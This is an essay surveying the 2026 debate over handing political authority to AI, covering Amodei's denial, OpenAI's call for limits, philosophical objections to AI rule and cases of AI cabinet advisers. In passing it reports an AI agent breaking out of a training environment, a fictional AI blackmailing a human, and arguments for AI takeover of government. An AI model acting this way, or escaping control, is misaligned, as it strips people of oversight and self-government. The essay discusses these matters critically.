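Teslo complains that concrete descriptions of life after a handover are hard to find. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. The best-known description comes from the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. In them, benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilisation that has abolished scarcity. Humans don't need to work and have few laws to obey. They live long and mostly enjoyable lives while the Minds look after the ships and artificial worlds that everyone depends on.

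Executives at AI companies mention the Culture novels often enough that one survey tracks it. The survey, which Teslo links to, covers what the companies' co-founders have said about the good future, including whether they accept that humans might end up as the AIs' well-kept pets. According to Parekh, Elon Musk calls the novels the best picture of a future with AI. In 2015 Musk feared that humans would become AI's pet Labradors, but by 2026 he had come to accept it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once called the Culture the closest picture of a good future.

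The novels show that life under AI rule could be worth living, which some critics doubt. They don't show that anyone could build such rulers, since the Minds are benevolent only because Banks wrote them that way. Even these Minds are not entirely open with their humans. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game-player into a mission for the Culture's intelligence service, and the ending implies that the blackmail was part of the service's plan. The Minds could defend the deception by its results, since the mission brings down a cruel empire, but the player had no say in it.

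### Who holds these views

Teslo's estimate of support is the most widely repeated. According to Parekh's report of her essay, she estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She based the estimate on conversations with people in and around the companies in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks when she published the essay. She did not survey anyone, and people who talk to a writer about handover may not be typical.

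"Some version" is also broad, since the people she describes include some who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence and some who are only resigned to one. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the figure as the share that "supports" handover. Other accounts also mix approval with expectation. The investor Bill Gurley, who brought the word to a wider public in November 2026, wrote of people who believe humanity should "or inevitably will" give AI control. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people there "don't always think it's good". Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects both the view and Ball's claim that a "silent consensus" exists.

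Axios published Mills's article about Anthropic on 25 November 2026. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She did not name her sources or say how many employees they meant. Mills also cited a company slide from several years earlier that had come out in a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

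Her evidence about Amodei himself came from his public remarks. He had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, that AI systems would one day lead research and give humans orders, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he imagined a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values. Mills also reported his view that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Only the remark about distributing resources comes close to describing a government, since a hospital, for example, could let an AI make life-critical decisions without giving it political office.

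Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) that he also called handing governance to AI a bad idea and said the argument against autocracy applied to it word for word. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

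The distinction answers most of the quotations, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Dividing an economy's output among citizens is also hard to class as a task like driving, since elected governments spend much of their time arguing about how to do it.

Other writers disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public except the slide, which he doubted was Amodei's own work. Williams replied on 5 December that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from the "much more explicit statements" of other leaders at Anthropic. One co-founder, Tom Brown, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, though Parekh lists him among those who expect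 it, not those who welcome it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else.

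## The case for keeping humans in office

Lovely's complaint about Amodei is that the public never got to decide, which would remain true even if the resulting AI governed superbly. Several older objections to rule by the wise also apply even when the ruler governs well. They matter more against Alexander than warnings about errors do, because he already assumes an aligned AI that no human can match.

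### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, made the best-known argument against epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He breaks the case for it into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on who made them.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
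3. Their knowledge gives those few the right to rule.

Estlund accepts the first two claims, that political questions have right answers and that some people know them better than others, though defenders of democracy often deny one or the other. He rejects the third, that this knowledge gives those people a right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no right to enforce that diet. Estlund calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy" and answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

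Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that no group proposed as wise enough to rule has such a justification. Even giving educated people extra votes would fail this test, because somebody could reasonably suspect them of sharing biases that nobody has identified yet. Equal votes avoid this objection. He also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than choosing laws at random.

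An AI would escape part of this objection. Epistocracy insults people by giving some of their neighbours more power than they have, while an AI ruler would put every citizen in the same position. A foreign conqueror would do the same, so equal treatment can't be the whole justification. The AI's record might strengthen its case more. People can reasonably doubt that professors are wiser than plumbers, but few could reasonably doubt the forecasts of an AI that had predicted recessions and epidemics better than anyone else for twenty years. But no such record could show that it was right about abortion, or about what the living owe to later generations, because people who disagree on those questions would also disagree about which answers counted as successes.

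Supporters of an AI president can find a better reply in Estlund's own book. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured, and he refuses. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because his refusal is wrong and therefore has no force. If an AI government would save millions of lives, refusing it might be just as wrong. This is a good argument for emergency powers but a weaker one for permanent rule, because the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the passengers are safe.

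The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers more support for an AI president. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is legitimate over people if obeying it would help them act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgment would. But he made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would include the choice of a spouse. The dispute is then whether the choice of a country's laws is also an exception.

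If voters elected an AI president of the kind Joshua Davis proposed, their vote would easily answer Estlund's question of what makes it boss. A vote for Alexander's God would not answer the question for long, because the voters' grandchildren would have had no vote and no way to reverse the decision.

### Reasons that citizens can check

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, modelled "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) on Estlund's argument. He holds that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms often improve decisions by finding patterns in more data than anyone could read, but this makes it harder for people to take part in the decisions or understand them. A government that relies on them could therefore lose legitimacy even as its decisions improve.

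Danaher considered two responses. Governments could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would then give up the algorithms' better results. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by having people review the outputs or by making the systems more transparent. He thought neither was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

Suppose an AI president closes a town's hospital, and is right to do so because the money will save more lives elsewhere. If its reason is that the town is shrinking, residents can check the figures, point to the new houses by the station, or argue that the distance to the next hospital matters more than the town's population. If the decision came from a weighting of forty million variables that nobody can put into words, residents can't tell whether they disagree with it.

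Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, three researchers in Sweden, developed the point in "Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy" (2022). They apply a standard under which a decision by an official or a judge is democratically legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' ends, rests on reasons that fit those ends, and leaves those reasons open to the public. A machine can fail this publicity requirement while getting every case right. Suppose a parliament creates a benefit for people who are too ill to work, and a model picks out the recipients from their shopping, including how much frozen food they buy. The model might identify them more accurately than a caseworker, but buying a lot of frozen food is not a reason why anyone deserves the benefit.

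The three judge a machine learning system by how far it replaces decisions that used to have accessible reasons, and by whether the institutions around it still require somebody to give reasons. They do not condemn every use of machine learning in government.

Advocates of AI rule can reply that human government is hardly transparent. Ministers hide their motives and don't always know them, and cabinets keep their papers secret for decades. An AI president could write out its reasons for every decision and answer each citizen's questions at any hour, which no human president could do. This reply is much stronger now than when Danaher wrote, because AI systems that then mostly produced scores can now produce arguments.

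A language model's explanation of a decision is itself generated output and may not describe what produced the decision. A sufficiently fluent system could justify almost anything. The same is true of ministers, and courts review their decisions anyway. A judge mostly asks whether the minister's stated reasons support the decision, and could review an AI's stated reasons in the same way.

An AI could meet the publicity requirement when people can follow its reasons. It would fail when the right decision depends on considerations that people can't understand, and a superintelligence would be most useful for those decisions. A government could forbid the AI to do anything it can't justify to people, but would then lose some of the benefits that were the point of the handover.

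### Answering for decisions

Citizens gain little from understanding a decision if nobody has to answer for it. Voters can end a human leader's career and courts can send one to prison, but it is unclear what would count as punishing a machine. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, raised this problem for autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that a machine cannot properly be held responsible for a killing unless it can be punished, and that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

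People use punishment to condemn wrongdoing as well as to prevent and deter it. Parents whose child died because of an unlawful order may want whoever gave it to understand what he did and to suffer for it. Retraining or deleting an AI president would not give them either, though it might prevent a repeat better than prison would. It might also deter misconduct, if training had made the system's conduct depend on what would happen to it afterwards.

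Supporters of an AI president can argue that accountability exists to restrain selfish rulers, so an aligned AI doesn't need it. If the AI already does what a president who feared the voters would do, the threat of removal wouldn't make it govern better. This seems right as far as incentives go, and anyone who grants that the AI rules well has to concede it.

The remaining argument is about status. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Citizens under an AI that answered to nobody would be in a similar position, however good their lives were. A handoverist might reply that a master who can't change his mind is not really a master, so an AI with permanently fixed aims would dominate no one. That defence is not available to Bentham's Bulldog, who wants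 AIs that revise their values, or to Alexander, whose God would choose its own direction.

Another solution is to make a human answer for the machine. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026), who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, proposes a general rule that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action affecting bystanders' safety or property, there must be a way to trace the action to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation. Presidents routinely take such actions. If the responsible human could overrule the AI, that person would in effect be the president and the AI would be an adviser. If not, the state would be punishing someone for decisions they had no power to stop.

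The developers are the other obvious candidates to hold accountable, and it would be fair to hold them liable for a defect in the system. But most of the decisions presidents have to answer for don't result from a defect. A president who raises the retirement age may have weighed everything properly and still owe an answer to the people who have to keep working. If that president is an AI, the company that trained it can't give that answer on its behalf.

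### Governing as something people do

John Stuart Mill was more interested in what being ruled does to people than in what a ruler owes them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he considered the saying that a good despot would be the best government, and imagined a despot with every advantage, including the ability to see everything. The result, he wrote, would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought that people who have no say in public affairs stop informing themselves about them, and that their minds and sympathies shrink as a result.

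Mill is an awkward ally for critics of handover, however. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and he defended despotism over peoples he considered backward, as long as it aimed to improve them. A handoverist could say that humans now stand to superintelligence as Mill thought Indians stood to Britain. Most people today think Mill was wrong about India, partly because the British governed it badly, but also because Indians had a claim to govern themselves even if the British were better administrators. Anyone who believes that accepts that self-government has value apart from its results, and so needs a reason beyond better administration to give it up to a machine.

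The ability to govern also decays without practice. Haddon's account of a new prime minister's first days describes civil servants who know how everything works briefing a politician who has spent years preparing. After thirty years of rule by AI, there would be no such civil servants or politicians. The constitution might still let people take the office back, but each year they would be less able to use that right. Even a successful trial handover would therefore be risky, because the longer it continued, the harder it would be to return to human government.

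Besides voting, people take part in politics by sitting on juries and local councils, joining parties, and contacting their representatives about matters such as bus routes. The reply that most people would hardly notice the loss is fair only for voting, since a single vote among tens of millions almost never changes anything and many citizens don't cast theirs.

Another reply is that an aligned AI would leave people plenty of self-government because they value it, just as people still play chess even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But a chess game doesn't have to settle anything, whereas governing means making binding decisions. A council whose decisions stood only while the AI agreed with them would be like a student council, which the school can overrule. Higher levels of government can overrule a real town council too, but the town's residents also vote for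 those governments.

In response to the charge of disenfranchisement, Bentham's Bulldog argues in a guest post for Forethought that far more beings may end up without a voice if there is no handoff, because future societies could contain enormous numbers of digital minds, AI systems with interests of their own, and give them no rights. One of the post's favoured ways of handing off power is to give AIs basic political rights. If AIs came to outnumber humans, they could then take over the government through ordinary elections. The argument depends on whether such systems will have interests that matter morally, which is far from settled. Even if they do, that gives humans a reason to share power with them, but doesn't show that humans should lose it.

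### If the state only provides services

Supporters of a handover who compare a president to a mail sorter would say that these arguments misunderstand what a state is for. Their comparison answers the objection about self-government, because nobody feels diminished when someone else sorts the mail. It also weakens the demand for accountability, since a customer mainly wants compensation when something goes wrong, and a company can pay that without anyone punishing its machines.

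The demand for reasons still has some force, but it is weaker than it first appears. Someone refused a state pension wants to know why, mostly to correct a mistake, and an appeals office could meet that need. Estlund's question is harder to dismiss than the comparison with a courier suggests, because customers can leave a courier, while a state imprisons people who refuse to pay for its services. A provider with that power needs more than competence to justify it.

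The comparison also leaves out the decisions about which services to provide, and to whom. A president or a legislature has to decide whether to have conscription, whom to let into the country and what counts as a marriage before there is anything to deliver. All four objections apply fully to those decisions. They therefore apply much less to an AI that runs the passport office than to an AI president, whose job includes setting priorities and deciding whether to go to war.

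Ball's essay suggests a different weakness in the comparison. A business serves its customers because it needs them. Ball says states have needed their people too, as soldiers, police officers, clerks and workers whose taxes fund the government. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, automated offices could replace the clerks, and the output of data centres could replace the taxes. A state that no longer needed its people's cooperation would have little reason to bargain with them. Ball warns that people could lose their power this way while elections carried on as normal, and he borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. A reliably aligned AI would serve people without needing anything from them, but they would then depend entirely on its alignment for the protection that mutual dependence used to provide.

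### The critics of 2026

*Introducing Intelligence Age* appeared in August 2026, before the dispute over handover had properly begun. In October, Ball gave a lecture at Harvard against what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the main force directing society. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* that he told the audience he despised this view, and said people in the industry share it because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

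Ball cited the labour market as evidence against inevitability. Someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, and who had heard what today's systems can do, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This shows that people can keep their positions for some time after machines could in principle take them, but not that they will. Ball acknowledged this, saying that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window". He published the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which he states that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

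Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, had made a related case in July. His essay, Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), takes its title from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem, as Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" did. Barak points out that the hobbyists who loved the poem in the 1970s wanted small, cheap computers that would free people from the giant machines of companies like IBM. Amodei had raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans. Barak likens this to an "AI parent", which he thinks is rather close to a benevolent dictator.

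Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, but he doesn't think it should therefore rule. He argues that the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He concludes that a well-behaved model is no substitute for a democratic process, and that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He also distrusts appeals to safety, citing the McCarthy period, when there really were Soviet spies but the country later decided it had given up too much freedom to fight them.

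This argument is more about power than wisdom, so it applies to some versions of handover more than others. Barak's checks and balances might restrain President Claude, which would face a human legislature and human courts, but they could not restrain Alexander's God. Alexander could reply that checks and balances exist because the presidents weren't saints, and Barak never quite explains why a nation that could get a saint should keep those checks. The best answer is probably the argument about status, that people who depend on a ruler's virtue are not free.

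Zhou argues that a machine can't be perfectly aligned with people, because each person's own wishes conflict. Much thinking about alignment assumes that people have, or could arrive at, a common set of wishes for a machine to carry out. A well-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition", the wishes that people would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. In Zhou's view nobody has such a thing, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. Zhou adds that some of their conflicts have no solution in which everyone wins, so a permanent peace would mean permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

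Every government creates losers, but under an elected one they need not be permanent. A party that loses an election can win the next one, and that is much of why it accepts the result. Alexander might answer that an AI could let people who disagree live in separate communities with their own rules. That would help with many disputes, but not with those about what other people may do, such as whether parents in another community may hit their children. Zhou also wrote his essay to put on record that "I do not consent". His daughter was about to be born, and he feared she would grow up in a future designed by someone else.

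Teslo applies the question of consent to all of humanity. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean once people had become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer, or when most of them would have agreed to that change. She also has not found a good account of how people would still be useful to one another. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she says that Silicon Valley used to promise people more power over their own lives, and that AI is its first technology with the stated goal of reducing human agency.

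### OpenAI's statement

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the paper and said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

In its statement, OpenAI denies that full alignment, Alexander's condition for a handover, would be enough. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Alexander could ask why anyone would need to control a perfectly aligned AI. OpenAI's answer is that human agency and freedom should be preserved for their own sake.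 It therefore agrees with those who value self-government apart from its results.

It proposes that AI companies agree on limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company show its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives to each correct word. The first stage of training lowers this average. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and that it doesn't capture what models gain by reasoning step by step.

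OpenAI's proposal names no first limit. It also doesn't say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that did not, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) was blunter, writing in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* that the statement is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does propose a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. But the limit can move, and without a number or anyone to enforce it, it doesn't yet constrain anyone.

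OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the dispute. It is a leading rival of Anthropic, the company writers most often accuse of favouring handover, and people who feared rule by Claude might prefer to buy from OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" who pushed back in Mills's article were largely repeating a line that often comes from OpenAI, and he quotes an observer who took some of Altman's recent remarks as thinly veiled criticism of Amodei. Ball and Barak work for OpenAI, and Barak decided to write his essay after a discussion with Altman, though both say they speak only for themselves. Teslo and Zhou reached similar conclusions from outside the company.

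A commercial motive is a reason to look at what the companies do, though it doesn't make an argument wrong. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a training environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. Faisal reports that on the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the training of its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer, and published detailed proposals for legislation. Altman and Brockman did not mention government. It would be hard to tell from this evidence which company was supposed to favour handover.

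### Whether the critics have a plan

Mowshowitz, who sees no better alternative to handover than not building superintelligence, argues that everyone who rejects handover still needs a plan. "The Plan is No Plan", he writes of the AI companies, whose leaders talk about doing something democratic and hope somebody will work out the details later, perhaps with the help of wiser AIs.

Mowshowitz tests this on a later post by Barak, which he admires. Barak suggests that people could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones never endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak says the current path will not achieve this. Doing so would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's shared limits would be such a cap if they included numbers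 and someone enforced them.

The challenge doesn't refute the objections. If permanent rule by a machine would wrong people, it would still wrong them even if every other option were bad, just as a conquest doesn't become legitimate because the defenders had no better plan. But anyone who thinks AI control is unacceptable, and can't explain how humans would keep control of something far more intelligent than they are, has a reason to oppose building it. Altman and Brockman accept that in principle when they say they would rather never build it, though in the same statement they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

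Critics also have to explain at what point using AI becomes handing power to it. Mowshowitz calls it uncharitable to accuse Anthropic of wanting to surrender "some decision-making power" to AI, because everyone who uses a coding agent has already done that. A company or ministry could go from delegating tasks to delegating its overall direction without anyone choosing when to do so. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to find out how far this has gone inside AI companies through reports on how much of their work the companies have automated.

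## The case for using AI without giving it the office

The simplest way to use AI without handing it power is to let it do whatever preparation it does well and have a human officeholder make the final decision. Choi Yong-jeon, president of the Korean Anti-Corruption Law Association, took this view at a forum in Seoul in July 2026. He wanted AI to remain a supporting tool, with constitutional safeguards and humans accountable for the results, according to *AI in Governance Requires Constitutional Safeguards, Says Korean Expert* (Farzan, 2026).

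Someone can agree with both Choi and Joshua Davis, who says politicians know too little and have too much to read. People who reject both an AI president and an AI adviser can also agree with Davis. They reject both because they would rather abolish the leader's role than help a leader perform it. The physicist César Hidalgo wants to replace politicians with millions of software agents, one for each citizen.

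### What an adviser would do

The need for help is clearest in local government. In research for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, Nick Clark looks at part-time councillors who receive many complex papers and have little time to read them. The full-time staff who write the papers know much more about the subject. Clark proposes AI tools to help councillors question what the staff tell them, and he includes an AI analysis of a council paper on Wellington's transport plan as an example.

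The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in using AI as an adviser at the top of government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system as an advisory member of those boards. The cabinet seems to have got its own adviser later. Ministers approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" only in early September 2026, and the announcement does not mention the earlier system by name.

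The Cabinet AI Advisor consists of 32 specialised AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* explains that the advisers estimate each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and national priorities, and make recommendations from an approved set of sources. They also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. Two weeks after the launch, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest emirate, held its first meeting with a similar platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

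So far this is an adviser's job, but at the same meeting the UAE cabinet approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions "supported by agentic AI technologies", meaning AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The stated purpose is continuity and speed. The AI is still an adviser if it only drafts decisions for ministers to approve, but if it issues routine decisions by itself, the country has moved some way towards algocracy. It is unclear from the official account which of these the system does, and the account includes no example of a recommendation that ministers turned down.

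### The president who asked Gemini

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used a publicly available chatbot in a political dispute. On 20 October 2026 the head of the country's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away, and the opposition said attending would compromise an agency that might have to investigate the president. The next day Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, his critics' position contradicted the Government Organization Act, which puts the agency under the president's authority.

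Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that one received a warning that attendance could make the agency look less independent, and another received the answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. The leader of the main opposition party asked about Lee's criminal trials, which courts suspended when he took office, and said the answer was that they should of course resume. Na Kyung-won, a member of the same party, accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee Jun-seok, who used to lead a smaller party, asked, "why not just replace the president with Gemini?"

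The president's office answered that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. This is a sensible division of work, but his post did not keep to it. The two sides disagreed about whether it was wise for the agency's head to sit in cabinet, and the Act can settle only who supervises the agency. Lee also said he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism was illogical, not because he lacked the answer. He had already made the decision, so he was using the chatbot to support it rather than to get advice.

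This makes Davis's point about ego more serious. He worried that a vain leader could ignore good advice, but a leader with a chatbot can also keep asking until he gets the advice he wants, perhaps without realising it. The research group AlgorithmWatch found that officials are sometimes told to add context to their prompts, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. In its tests, changing the name sometimes reversed the policy that the chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence". A civil servant can also slant advice to please a minister, but colleagues may notice, and the civil servant may have to defend the advice later.

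Lee was at least open about what he did. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI, but when asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han (2026) contrasts the two presidents in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. Lee's critics could put their own questions to the same system and publish the results within hours, which nobody can do with a private conversation.

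Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, published her full answers to a Korean journalist's questions about the affair as *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). She treats controlling a president who uses AI as part of the older problem of controlling presidents. She sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well, and argues that the more important a person's decisions are, the more that person needs to be in a network that holds power to account.

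She advises leaders to say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. A chatbot's list of sources isn't enough, because there is no reason to believe its answer came from them. Somebody has to read the sources and see whether they agree with the answer. On hard questions she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, as she would ask several people from different fields. She also warns that anyone who uses AI for sensitive decisions has to think about espionage.

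Consulting several models would protect a president from the quirks of any one of them, but a slanted question might still get the same slanted answer from them all. It would be safer to have someone other than the president write the questions. For example, the cabinet office could submit each proposal to the models in a standard form, and the opposition could add its own questions.

### Whether the human still decides

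A leader who wants advice from an AI may still end up approving whatever it recommends. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone got about 46 percent of the problems right, compared with 71 percent for those given correct advice and 31 percent for those given wrong advice. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

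At these rates, human review would make a highly accurate AI's decisions worse. Suppose an AI adviser is right about 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a minister reviews them as those participants did. The minister would catch only one of the five mistakes and overturn about seven good recommendations, so the government would make the right decision 89 times instead of 95. Review at these rates improves such decisions only if the AI is right less than about 73 percent of the time. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, faulty advice still made people less accurate even when they had incentives for accuracy.

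People who know their subject seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested people who had no stake in the task, often paid online workers judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and where such experts did show it, the evidence was much weaker. Ministers have more reason to care about a decision than someone paid by the task. But many of them are not experts in what they decide, and according to the survey the bias is stronger when the task is to predict something, as it usually is in government.

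Training may help people reject an AI system's wrong advice without making them more willing to accept its right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Participants identified something for themselves, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to switch to a wrong answer, but just as reluctant to switch to a right one.

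Another study, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, suggests that people may follow advice mostly when it suits them. Participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The paper calls this selective adherence and distinguishes it from automation bias. A president who behaved this way would use the AI as cover for what he already believed rather than approve whatever it recommended, which is roughly what the opposition accused Lee of doing.

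The design of the procedure also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A cabinet that made ministers write a paper to reject a recommendation, but let them accept it with a signature, would recreate the first condition. It could instead make them record their own view before they see the AI's, as in the West Point experiment. That would make decisions slower, though, and most governments adopt these systems to save time.

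### A president with obedient machines

An AI adviser could also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the president in charge of a government that does whatever he wants. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked at the US Department of Justice, made this argument in a lecture published by the Institute for Law and AI. He thinks the main limit on American presidents has been practical, because the nearly three million people who work for the executive branch can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

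AI could remove that limit. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a scenario in which developers train a model, "TrumpGPT", on a president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would run every memo and draft rule through it to see whether the president would approve, and officials would occasionally check a sample of its answers with the president. Even a hard-working president can have views on only perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. The model would supply an answer on everything else, from wetland permits to organic labels. Unitary executive theory, which many conservative lawyers hold, says the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Such a model would make that control possible in practice for the first time.

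He describes four other ways in which AI would add to the president's power:

- **Emergencies.** AI helps foreign attackers, so threats that justify emergency powers might never end, and the surveillance set up for one crisis would remain for the next.
- **Enforcement.** Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue only serious cases. A system that detected every visa overstay could enforce the law far more severely than Congress intended.
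- **Persuasion.** The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech, and AI could send every citizen a different message at almost no cost.
- **Secrecy.** Classification already hides national security decisions from Congress and the courts. When an AI makes the decision, even the officials in charge may be unable to explain it.

None of this requires superintelligence. Rozenshtein's real-world example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used one of Meta's language models to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning or returning to the office. Sorting replies is much simpler than supplying the president's opinion on every permit, but today's systems are far more capable than that one.

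His scenarios also show that AI could make the presidency stronger than ever while leaving the human president less involved in what the government does. In one of them, a military AI detects an intrusion into the electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning and takes down a foreign country's air defences within three minutes, and the president learns of it over breakfast. TrumpGPT raises a similar doubt. If the president has never thought about wetlands, the "presidential" opinion on them is the model's guess, and the AI is in effect making the decision in his name.

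Rozenshtein rejects the argument that the arrangement is more democratic because voters elected the president and not the officials who stand in his way. He thinks professional independence and dissent inside the bureaucracy may be what protects Americans from tyranny. Dean Ball gives a similar warning about a state that no longer needs its people's cooperation.

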